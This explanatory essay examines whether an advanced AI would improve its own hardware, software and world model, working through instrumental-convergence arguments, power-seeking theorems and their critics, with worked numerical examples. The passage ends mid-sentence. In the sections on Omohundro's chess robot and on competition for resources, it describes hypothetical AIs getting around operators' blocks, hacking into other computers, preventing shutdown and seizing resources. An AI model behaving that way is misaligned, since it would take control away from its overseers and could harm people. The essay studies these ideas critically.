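# How an advanced AI might improve its own hardware, software and world model, and what could limit it

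## Three ways an AI could become more capable

An AI system can become more capable by running on more or faster machines, using better algorithms, or working from a more accurate model of the world. Take a driverless taxi whose goal is to reach the airport without breaking the law. A faster onboard chip lets the taxi compare more possible manoeuvres in a tenth of a second. A better planning algorithm finds a good manoeuvre with fewer comparisons. A map that includes this morning's roadworks keeps the taxi from planning a route down a closed road.

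Some AI systems already write code and run experiments that help build newer AI systems. Since the 1960s, researchers have argued about whether this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement to AI makes it better at producing further improvements. The process might speed up, continue at a steady pace or gradually stop, and much of the disagreement is about quantities that people can at least try to measure.

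### Hardware, software and world model

These three categories come from the physicist Max Tegmark's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which lists better hardware, better software and a better world model as things that would help an AI with almost any goal.

Hardware means the chips, data centres and power supply that an AI runs on. It provides compute, the amount of calculation available for training a model, trying out research ideas or running the finished product. If a chatbot gives the same answers twice as fast after its operator moves it to newer chips, only the hardware has improved. Tegmark defined the category more broadly to include sensors and actuators (motors, arms, anything that moves). He also counted making better use of existing equipment, as well as acquiring more.

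Software means the algorithms, training methods and surrounding programs that turn compute into capability. A phone that transcribes speech more accurately after an overnight update, on the same chip, has had a software improvement. One measure of software progress is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the training compute needed to reach a given capability halves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to predict text as accurately as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, an average of roughly two and a half times a year.

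A world model is what a system has learned that lets it predict events and the effects of its actions. *AI and World Models* (2026) includes a stricter definition from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which requires persistent, stable internal representations of particular things that can be updated, much as a physics engine keeps track of objects. A navigation app that learns a bridge has closed has a better world model, even though its route-finding algorithm hasn't changed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, says that a system with a good model of its environment can simulate possible futures and plan far ahead.

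Software and world model are hard to separate in current systems because a single training run gives the same network both skills and knowledge. A rough test is whether an improvement would lose value if the world changed. A better map becomes outdated when new roads are built, so it counts as an improvement to the world model, while a faster route-finding algorithm would still be faster and so counts as an improvement to software.

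Other published lists use different categories. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) has levels for hardware, learning, code and the goal system, but no separate level for the world model. Genewein and colleagues sort recursive improvement by whether it happens through code and designs (including chip designs), data that later systems reuse, or division of labour among many AI agents.

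### Final goals and sub-goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and a sub-goal, or instrumental goal, because it helps to reach another goal. For the taxi, arriving at the airport is the final goal and charging the battery is a sub-goal. Getting a better chip could also become a sub-goal if the taxi had a way to do it.

Much of the literature on advanced AI relies on this distinction because it explains how an AI might seek greater capability even if nobody told it to and capability is not part of its final goal. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extra resources, continued operation or greater freedom of action could acquire instrumental value for a system, depending on the system and the constraints around it. Improving a capability also takes time, which can interfere with the task itself. For example, if a taxi spends an hour perfecting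 its map while the passenger waits, its world model improves but the passenger misses the flight.

### One improvement, several improvements, and a loop

A single improvement raises capability once, and some improvements do not last. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes local improvement, where a system revises its behaviour within one episode and keeps nothing afterwards, from adaptation that carries over into later use.

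When several kinds of improvement happen at once, their effects multiply. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, that spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade, and that algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year or more. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute". Human engineers and investors could produce all of this growth without help from AI.

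A recursive loop needs a further ingredient, which is that the gain must raise the ability to make the next gain. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, set out three levels that make the difference clear:

- **Modification.** The program changes its own code without getting better at anything. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves in this way to escape detection.
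- **Improvement.** The program gets better at its task, for instance by tuning its own settings, but its basic algorithm stays much the same. Large gains come early, and after that the returns shrink.
- **Recursive improvement.** Each new version is better than the last at making the next version. In Yampolskiy's phrase, the system "gets better at getting better".

His example of a process that falls short of recursive improvement is an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. A compiler given its own source code might speed itself up by 20 per cent on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second, and not at all after a few more. Whatever the exact figures, the gains run out because a faster compiler applies the same optimisations in less time but doesn't acquire new ones.

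Yampolskiy applied the same reasoning to hardware. Almost any program performs better with more memory or a faster processor, but buying these does not make the program better at improving itself. He argued that to count as recursive, the system would have to engineer a faster kind of memory rather than add more of the existing kind. He concluded that hardware gains generally speed a system up, while new algorithms make it better at improving itself.

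That seems right for a chess program or a taxi, but it is less clear for a program that designs chips. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI designers need two years of working time to double processor speed, and they run on the new processors, then the next doubling takes one calendar year, the one after that six months, and so on. The designers never become cleverer, yet the endless series of doublings takes only four calendar years in total. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would interrupt it well before then. Still, the example shows that a faster chip can be part of a loop when it speeds up the making of faster chips.

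### Good's argument and the premise it needs

The best-known statement of the loop is half a century older than any system that could attempt it. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. Let an ultraintelligent machine be one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
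3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The reasoning in steps 1 to 3 is coherent. Step 4 needs an extra premise, because the ability to design a better machine does not show how much better the machine will be or how long the work will take.

Chalmers calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also shows how it could fail. A 10 per cent increase in intelligence might yield only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine would still design a better one, as step 3 requires. But if each gain is half the one before, even an endless series of improvements would raise intelligence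 only about 21 per cent above its starting point.

Step 4 can also fail if design times grow too quickly. If each generation is 10 per cent better than its predecessor but takes twice as long to design, improvement continues indefinitely but keeps slowing down. Chalmers adds that a machine capable of building its successor might still not do so, because of a disaster, deliberate prevention or disinclination.

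None of this refutes Good, whose conclusion could still be true. It does move the argument from logic to measurement.

### Elasticity and the three growth regimes

Cunningham and colleagues restate the missing premise in economic terms. A feedback loop exists when a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow. They point out that most technologies arguably have such a loop, so its strength matters more than its existence. The measure of strength is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed.

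Let $A$ be the level of a technology, for instance algorithmic efficiency, and let $\dot A$ be the amount by which it improves per year. Write $\varepsilon$ for the elasticity of $\dot A$ with respect to $A$: when the technology is one per cent better, yearly improvement is $\varepsilon$ per cent larger. If $\varepsilon$ is constant, the growth rate of the technology is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c\,A^{\varepsilon-1}$$

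where $c$ stands for everything outside the loop that stays fixed, such as the number of human researchers. Everything depends on the sign of the exponent. If a one per cent better technology raises yearly improvement by less than one per cent, the exponent is negative and the growth rate falls as the technology advances. At exactly one per cent the exponent is zero, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. Above one per cent, the growth rate rises with the technology itself. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration: progress keeps speeding up even though outside inputs have stopped growing.

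The table shows three cases, each starting at a level of 1 and a growth rate of 10 per cent a year.

| Elasticity | Growth rate once the technology is four times better | Level after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% a year | 4 |
| 1 | 10% a year | about 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 20% a year | no finite value |

The technology keeps improving even as its growth rate falls. With an elasticity of 0.5, it is four times better after twenty years. At the other end, the formula gives an infinite level at year 20. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for infinite capability in finite time, while many other writers use it for any very fast rise. No physical process reaches infinity, and Genewein and colleagues expect friction to bend such a curve into an S-shape well before that point. The elasticity can also change over time, so a loop might exceed the threshold for a while,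 produce a spurt of growth and then drop below it.

Past studies put the elasticity well below one in long-established industries, from agriculture to semiconductors. Ideas there get harder to find, so steady growth has taken ever more research effort. AI adds a second path to the ordinary one, because better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of this path by multiplying the elasticities along it, then add the result to the ordinary effect of $A$ on its own improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that one per cent better algorithms raise AI capability by 0.8 per cent, and that one per cent more capability raises the yearly improvement in algorithms by 0.5 per cent. The path through AI then contributes 0.4. If the ordinary effect is 0.5, the total is 0.9, which is still below one, so growth fades even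 with AI's help.

A steep curve on a chart of AI progress is therefore not enough to show which regime holds. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a closely related threshold from a different model, in which the threshold depends on how strong the feedback is relative to how quickly further progress becomes harder. In the simplest version of that model, more money, chips or researchers speed up progress without moving the system across the threshold. A system can also cross it before anyone notices an acceleration.

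### An AI that improves itself, and a company that improves AI

The growth formula has no term for who runs the loop or why, so it fits two very different situations that writers often treat as one.

An AI might improve itself because greater capability serves its own final goal, which is the case Tegmark's list addresses. Peter Salib summarizes the standard argument that an AI that gained the ability to improve itself would do so, because improved capabilities are useful for achieving essentially any goal.

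A company might instead direct AI to build better AI, which is already happening in part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the company's Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase. People still chose which problems to work on. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote that it had not reached that point.

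In the company's loop, the AI does not need to want to become more capable. It completes the tasks that engineers assign, and the product is usually a new model that replaces the old one. Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute that implementing new capabilities does not require "self modification". The critic Eryk Salvaggio, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), asks what exactly the "self" is supposed to be. For Genewein and colleagues, the word describes only the structure of the process, in which AI research produces AI that does AI research. Burtsev likewise locates the loop in the whole research system, including its people, laboratories and computers. Yampolskiy, however, classified recursive improvement by mixed teams of humans and AI as "indirect", and doubted that the word "self" applied while the human scientists remained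 unenhanced.

Different arguments apply when an AI improves itself and when a company uses its AI to help develop the next model. Whether an AI would choose to improve itself depends on its goals, including whether it could count on an improved version to keep them. A company has its own reasons to continue, and it tries to set each new model's goals itself. Its development cycle would continue even if the AI declined every chance to upgrade itself, as long as the AI did the research the company assigned.

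## The view that almost any goal makes self-improvement worth pursuing

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the standard case that an AI would try to improve itself almost whatever its final goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives" to understand their own workings, improve themselves, protect their goals and gather resources. By drives he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word, because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people have no drive to fill out their tax returns, but do so to avoid trouble that would spoil their other plans.

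Both writers had in mind an AI that acts on its own goal. If a company orders its AI to build a better one, the argument is not needed to explain why the AI would do so.

### A robot that only wants to play chess

*AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of Omohundro's (2009) conference presentation of the paper, uses a chess-playing robot as an example. Most of the robot's actions affect one game, but a change to its own algorithms affects every game it will play from then on. If it can make those algorithms more efficient, or learn faster, it will have "better performance forever".

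A mistake would last just as long. If the robot accidentally changed its goal while rewriting its code, it might spend the rest of its existence on something other than chess. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely and to set out their goals explicitly before changing anything. (Whether the danger could put an AI off the idea altogether is a separate dispute.)

He doubted that simple barriers would stop the process. If the operators block access to the robot's machine code, a capable robot will look for a way around the block, as it would with any other obstacle to winning at chess. If they make it averse to editing itself, it might build a second agent to do the modified computations, or add a new layer on top of its existing software and edit only the new layer.

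Omohundro also drew on economics. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They could drive in circles forever, using up time and fuel without ending up anywhere they like better. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that avoids all such loops behaves as if it gives each outcome a numerical score, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest average score, weighted by probability. Omohundro concluded that a self-improving AI would remove its own inconsistencies unless doing so took too many resources, and so come to resemble the rational agent of economic theory.

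### Bostrom's thesis and the limits he put on it

Bostrom began with the idea that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligent machine's only final goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. If the thesis is right, we can infer little about a machine's goals from the fact that it is intelligent.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis might help us predict some of an advanced AI's methods. He argues that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Three of the five he discussed are close to Tegmark's hardware, software and world model.

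Bostrom thought agents would value cognitive enhancement because better reasoning generally leads to better decisions, and that they would value many kinds of information for similar reasons. He thought they would also want better technology, including more efficient algorithms, which let a software agent think faster on the hardware it already has. They would want resources too, since an AI could use extra matter and energy to build computers, backup systems or defences. He argued that this holds even for an AI that cares only about one small region of space, because it could use outside resources to protect the region and to build computers that work out how best to use it.

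The paper's argument is more qualified than many summaries of it. Bostrom wrote that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence, and that an agent may prefer to know less if knowledge takes too much time or storage. His example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. He also disagreed with Omohundro's simple account of rationality, since an agent that never meets a bookmaker able to exploit its inconsistent beliefs loses little by holding them and saves the effort of sorting them out.

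His strongest claim is that an agent with a fairly unbounded goal would place a very high value on cognitive enhancement if it were in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it likes. For other agents, the value depends on the goal and the circumstances.

### Why free information helps with any goal

A mathematical proof supports the case for a better world model. In 1967 I. J. Good, the statistician who had predicted an intelligence explosion two years earlier, proved that evidence that takes no resources to gather never lowers the expected utility of a decision. The philosopher Brian Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the result in unpublished notes in the 1920s.

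Suppose the driverless taxi can take a tunnel or a ring road to the airport. There is a 70 per cent chance that the tunnel is open, in which case the passenger arrives with 40 minutes to spare. If it is closed, the taxi has to turn back and the passenger arrives with no time to spare. The ring road always leaves 25 minutes. The tunnel is the better choice because it leaves 28 minutes on average.

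Now suppose the taxi can first receive a traffic report that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the tunnel is open or closed. In the table, each figure under a report is the average number of minutes to spare after that report, multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

| Choice | Report: open (62% chance) | Report: closed (38% chance) | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the tunnel | 22.4 | 5.6 | 28 |
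| Always take the ring road | 15.5 | 9.5 | 25 |
| Take the better road after each report | 22.4 | 9.5 | 31.9 |

The last row takes the larger number from each column, so its total cannot be smaller than the total of either row above. That is the whole proof, and it works for any number of actions and reports. Writing $a$ for an action, $e$ for a piece of evidence and $EU(a\mid e)$ for the expected utility of the action given the evidence,

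$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a\mid e)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_e P(e)\,EU(a\mid e).$$

The left side is the value of looking before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. In this example the report is worth 3.9 minutes. If it were right only 55 per cent of the time, the tunnel would be the better choice after either report, and listening to it would save no time. The guarantee applies only to averages, since the taxi can still take the wrong route after an honest but mistaken report.

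Nothing in the proof depends on what the agent wants. The numbers could stand for minutes, chess wins or digits of pi. That makes it unusually good support for a claim about almost any goal, provided that its conditions hold:

- The evidence has to be free. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, spell out that this excludes costs in time and lost opportunities as well as money. If the taxi has to wait five minutes for the report, it should leave without it.
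- Looking must not change the facts that matter or the value of the available actions. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to make sure that it still is. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the case of a reader who learns who the villain is before choosing a crime novel, and so no longer enjoys it.
- The agent must be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action.
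- The possible pieces of evidence must not overlap, so that the agent always knows exactly which one it has received.

Ahmed and Salow show how the last condition, which seems harmless, can fail. In their example, an observer looks at an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in any of 60 directions, and can judge its position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, the observer can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the observer becomes about 67 per cent confident that the number is even, which is wrong. The same error occurs at every position. Someone who offers the observer a choice of two bets, one on odd and one on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar, will win every time the observer looks first. An observer who does not look will sensibly refuse both bets.

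The example assumes that the observer treats all three positions as equally likely. Ahmed and Salow discuss the objection that a real observer would be most confident in the middle one, so looking could help. But a machine with blurry sensors could be in a similar position if it misjudged how blurry they were. Skyrms also notes that the theorem fails in a rival decision theory that treats an agent's own choice as evidence about the world, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to agents whose beliefs are too vague to express as single probabilities.

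For most everyday decisions, these exceptions probably matter less than the assumption in Good's theorem that information is free. Collecting data, storing it and training on it all take time and compute. The theorem gives an agent a reason to accept relevant information when it is free, but it does not show how much time and compute the agent should use to improve its world model.

### From the final goal down to money and electricity

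Omohundro's robot can also show how one sub-goal leads to another.

1. The robot's final goal is to win as many games of chess as possible.
2. To win more games, it needs to predict its opponents' moves, plan further ahead and examine more positions per second.
3. To do that, it could look for new algorithms, gather records of more games, or design faster chips.
4. For this work it needs money, energy, access to its own code and to other computers, and enough time without interruption to finish.

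Each level serves the one above it. Omohundro's example becomes alarming at the fourth level. In a longer account on his website, Self-Aware Systems, the robot learns of computers connected to the internet and has a reason to break into them, because running its programs there could help it play better chess. It also has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't play chess while unplugged.

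No actual chess program does any of this. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that none could, because a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of moves and positions that it searches. Buying electricity is not a move in chess, so more computing power would only make the program search more chess positions. This argument seems right about ordinary chess programs, but it is less convincing for an agent whose world model includes its computer, operators and electricity supply, and which can act on them. The essay anticipates a reply about algorithms with wider search spaces.

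An agent that could work on all of these sub-goals would have good reasons to start with software and its world model. It could test a new algorithm or read new records on the machine it already has. A new chip requires a design, a factory and somewhere to install it, and people control most of those steps. But an agent with money and an account could quickly rent existing computers.

The order of improvements matters more if earlier ones speed up later work. Suppose an agent needs 10 days to find an algorithm that makes it 1.5 times as capable, and 60 days to design a chip that makes it three times as capable. Suppose also that a more capable agent does either job proportionately faster. If it starts with the algorithm, it can then design the chip in 40 days, so both jobs take 50 days. If it starts with the chip, the algorithm then takes about three days, so both jobs take about 63 days.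 This leaves out the time needed to manufacture the chip.

So far this is only a chain of reasons running down from the final goal. It becomes a loop when a gain at a lower level makes the agent better at the work on the levels above, which makes the next gain easier. For example, the robot's money has to buy working chips, the chips have to improve its planning, and the better planning has to help it earn more money or design better chips. A sub-goal can be reasonable without creating a loop. If nobody will sell the robot any chips, the money has no effect on its chess. If it buys a large collection of opening moves instead, it will win more games but will be no better at writing algorithms or making money.

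### How many upgrades are worth making?

Even when improvements build on one another, an agent has to stop improving itself at some point and do its intended job. Suppose an agent has 100 days, and its output equals its capability multiplied by the number of days left when it starts work. Its capability begins at 1, and each upgrade takes 10 days.

If every upgrade multiplies capability by 1.5, output after $n$ upgrades is

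$$1.5^n\,(100-10n).$$

The table compares this with a case where the first upgrade adds 50 per cent, the second 25 per cent, the third 12.5 per cent, and so on.

| Upgrades | Output if every gain is 50% | Output if gains halve each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 135 | 135 |
| 2 | 180 | 150 |
| 3 | 236 | 148 |
| 4 | 304 | 134 |
| 7 | 513 | 71 |
| 8 | 513 | 47 |
| 9 | 384 | 24 |

If upgrades bring steady gains, the agent should spend 70 or 80 of its 100 days on them, which lets it produce about five times as much as an agent that began work at once. If the gains shrink, it should stop after two upgrades. The first upgrade brings the same gain in both cases, so the agent cannot tell from that result whether later gains will shrink.

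If $T$ days remain, another upgrade is worthwhile when the gain is larger than $10/(T-10)$. With 80 days left, the agent needs a gain of more than about 14 per cent, so the third upgrade in the shrinking case, which offers 12.5 per cent, is not worthwhile. With 30 days left, it needs more than 50 per cent.

If each upgrade took one day instead of ten, the same shrinking gains would justify six upgrades, and output would reach about 221. A short deadline makes upgrading less worthwhile. If an agent has only 20 days, and each upgrade takes ten days and raises daily output by 50 per cent, it should start work immediately, because one upgrade would reduce its total output from 20 to 15.

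The example supports part of Omohundro's case, because the calculation is the same whether the agent is producing chess wins or digits of pi. But the calculation depends on the deadline, the time each upgrade takes and the size of the gains. It also assumes that more output is always better, which would not be true for an agent with a fixed quota. Measurements would be needed to show whether real improvements to AI compound in this way.

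### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued mostly from examples. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of the claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. The chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. A reward function gives every state a score, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions so as to earn the most reward possible.

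Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it at a state $s$, they take the best result an optimal agent could get from there under one reward function, then average over many reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the highest total reward available from $s$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts the reward at $s$ because the agent is already there and can't change it. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, because the larger of two random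 numbers is 2/3 on average.

A simple example shows how the main result works. An agent can go left and shut down for good, or go right and settle permanently in one of two other states. If the three final states have independent random rewards and the agent cares only about its long-run average, the best one is on the right two times out of three. With nine final states on the right, the best one would be on the right nine times out of ten.

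The general proof relies on symmetry. Suppose the right side of the environment contains a copy of everything on the left, plus some extra options. For any reward function that makes going left the best choice, swapping the rewards on the left with those on the matching part of the right makes going right the best choice. So going right is best for at least as many reward functions as going left. Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with symmetries like this, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. They note that many environments where the agent can be shut down or destroyed have these symmetries.

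The definition of power does not by itself imply that an action leading to more power is more likely to be optimal, since extra options don't help if reaching them requires a detour. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal with a probability of 1/3, while another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with a probability of 2/3.

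The theorems apply to optimal policies in environments with a finite number of states. A trained neural network is not an optimal policy, and Turner and colleagues left extending the theory to learned policies for future work. They also made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible.

The theorems also concern agents that follow an optimal policy. Such an agent has no use for a better planning algorithm, because it already chooses the best action every time. The theorems therefore give some support to the lowest level of the robot's list, where it seeks access and freedom from interruption, but they do not show that an imperfect agent would spend time making itself smarter.

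### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to Bostrom's step from the claim that something would be useful to have to the claim that agents are likely to pursue it. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take and might fail anyway. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* separates the same two claims.

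In another of Gallow's examples, an AI's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its own mind would only delay the delivery. Self-improvement also isn't worth pursuing in the 100-day example when the deadline is short enough.

Gallow tests the thesis more generally by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represents her desires as a randomly chosen function that gives a number to every way the world could be. He then asks whether an ideally rational Sia, given $n$ options, would choose any of them with a probability greater than $1/n$.

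Gallow finds three such biases. Sia tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, and give her more choices later. He finds no similar bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or acquiring resources. The bias towards having more choices later partly resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow does not think it amounts to seeking power in any ordinary sense. The bias towards preserving her desires is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

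One reply is that improving itself could have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence than for a person. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent does not want, so a claim that the downsides are small is already a claim about its desires. That is a fair answer in general, but losing time is a downside for any agent with a deadline, and an agent that works faster would lose less of it. In the earlier example, the number of worthwhile upgrades rises from two to six only because each upgrade takes less time.

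A more serious reply challenges the assumption that an AI's desires would be random. Engineers train systems to win games, write programs or find drugs, and more capability usually helps with tasks like these. When Gallow discussed a draft of the paper online, he said this was where he could see room to object, and asked critics which distribution of desires they would use instead. In the paper, he calls it a fair concern that training an AI for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task, but he sets this aside because he is testing Bostrom's argument on its own terms.

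His objection therefore seems strong against the claim that almost any possible goal would lead an agent to improve itself, but weaker against the narrower claim that the open-ended goals developers are likely to give an AI would do so. Even with those goals, whether self-improvement is worthwhile depends on what each upgrade requires and how much it adds.

### Competition for the same resources

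Some of the robot's sub-goals need not put it in conflict with anyone. If it discovers a better chess algorithm, people can use that algorithm too. But any chips, electricity, land or money it uses are no longer available to others. Seeking freedom from interruption can be worse still, since the robot may take away people's ability to switch it off.

An AI with a harmless goal might become a catastrophic risk in this way. Turner and colleagues recall a thought experiment by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an agent that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the planet and everyone on it into computing resources. Bostrom makes a similar argument about an AI that calculates digits of pi. It might cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced the most digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, it would have a reason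 to do so, even without hostility towards anyone.

An AI could want more resources without trying to destroy every rival. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with countries, which often seek power without going that far, perhaps because they place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI that wanted more electricity might buy it, either because it cared enough about people or because taking the electricity by force was too risky.

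How many resources an agent would want depends partly on how long its upgrades remain worthwhile. In the 100-day example, the agent with shrinking gains stops after two upgrades. With 1,000 days and steady gains of 50 per cent, an agent would keep upgrading until about day 970. If its upgrades required more chips and electricity, it would have a reason to keep acquiring them for almost all of that time.

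## The view that an AI would stop early or decline

An AI that could improve itself might still have good reasons to stop after a few upgrades, or never to begin. Its goal might not require more capability, or it might doubt that an improved version would keep that goal. People also might not need a self-improving AI, because they could direct simpler systems to do the same work.

### Goals that can be finished

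The 100-day example assumed that more output is always better. Suppose instead that an AI's final goal is to make one million paperclips, and that its present machines can make them by Friday. This goal is bounded, meaning that an agent can fully meet it. Once the AI has made the millionth paperclip, a faster chip or a better algorithm would no longer help. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts that a wide range of goals would lead an agent to seek things like resources. But he argues that not all goals would, and that systems with bounded goals could together provide a comprehensive range of services.

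Bostrom replies that the AI can never be completely sure it has finished. Gans (2018) restates this argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, using an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI might have miscounted, so it keeps recounting and builds more and more computing equipment to check its counts. In a similar example from Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), an AI told to clean the dust from one room uses a large share of the world's resources to recheck its work.

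This reply depends on the AI seeing some drawback in counting again. Suppose the AI is 99.9 per cent sure after one count, and each further count, with any corrections it leads to, removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The second count raises the chance of success by 0.09 percentage points and the third by 0.009. Every further count helps a little, so an AI that cares about nothing else has a reason to count forever. But if each count has a drawback that the AI considers as bad as a drop of 0.01 percentage points in the chance of success, it will count a second time but not a third.

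So doubt alone is not enough; the AI must also give no weight to the time, electricity and materials it uses. A designer could penalise their use, though it is hard to write down a penalty for everything people care about. Or the designer could tell the AI to stop once it is 99 per cent sure. But a plan to cover a continent with counting machines also meets that threshold, and the rule doesn't favour a more modest plan.

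If designers can give an AI a bounded goal, that still seems a good reason to expect it to improve itself a few times rather than endlessly. But many of the things developers want from AI, such as new medicines or more revenue, have no obvious end point.

### The AI's own alignment problem

Omohundro expected an AI both to improve itself and to protect its goals. Salib argues that these two sub-goals conflict. An AI that considers building a more capable successor is in much the same position as people who consider building superhuman AI. It has no guarantee that the successor will share its goals, and it may be unable to stop the successor if it doesn't. (He uses words like "fear" as metaphors for how such a system would act.)

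He considers several ways around the problem. In one, an AI trained to make paperclips copies its objective function, the formula that scored it during training, into a stronger AI. If the formula rewards each system only for its own paperclips, the two AIs will compete for the same steel.

The two systems could instead share a single score, so that they gain or lose together. But training may still give the successor a different goal. In Salib's example, the first AI has learned to value bending metal into clips, because bending earned rewards in training. The successor discovers that casting clips in moulds is faster, and learns to value casting. The successor is better by the formula's standard, but the first AI would consider casting a waste of metal.

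Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and it happens in real systems. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI learned to open locked chests in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When the researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. An AI could not easily copy its real goal into its successor to avoid this problem, because the goal is spread across billions of parameters that no one knows how to read.

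Whether an AI would decline to improve itself depends on which abilities it gains first. Salib considers the six possible orders in which an AI could learn to improve itself, to recognise the danger of doing so and to align a successor. He expects recognising the danger to come first, since ordinary filmgoers can follow the argument and GPT-4 could already explain it. He expects alignment to come last, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than one that is also aligned. If so, an AI that became able to improve itself would already understand the danger but would not yet be able to do it safely. He predicts that AI progress will level off for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

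A risk that an AI can explain may still be worth taking. Suppose an upgrade would make an AI 1.5 times as productive, but might change its goal so badly that, judged by its present goal, all later output would be worthless. The upgrade raises expected output if the AI has more than a two-thirds chance of keeping its goal. If that chance is 90 per cent for each upgrade, ten upgrades would raise expected output about 20-fold, even though the AI would have only a 35 per cent chance of keeping its original goal through all ten.

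An AI with a bounded goal should be more cautious. If it already has a 90 per cent chance of success, no upgrade can raise that above 100 per cent, so it should refuse any upgrade that has less than a 90 per cent chance of preserving the goal. All of this assumes that an AI has reason to protect its present goals, which *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes.

### A model in which the AI must delegate

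The economist Joshua Gans reached a related conclusion earlier, with a formal model. Gans starts from a "jungle" economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything that a weaker one owns. People have strengths from 0 to 1. A paperclip-making AI begins with a strength of 0 and no resources, but can spend resources to become stronger. If people of strength $s$ hold resources $f(s)$, and reaching strength $y$ costs $c(y)$, the AI chooses $y$ to make

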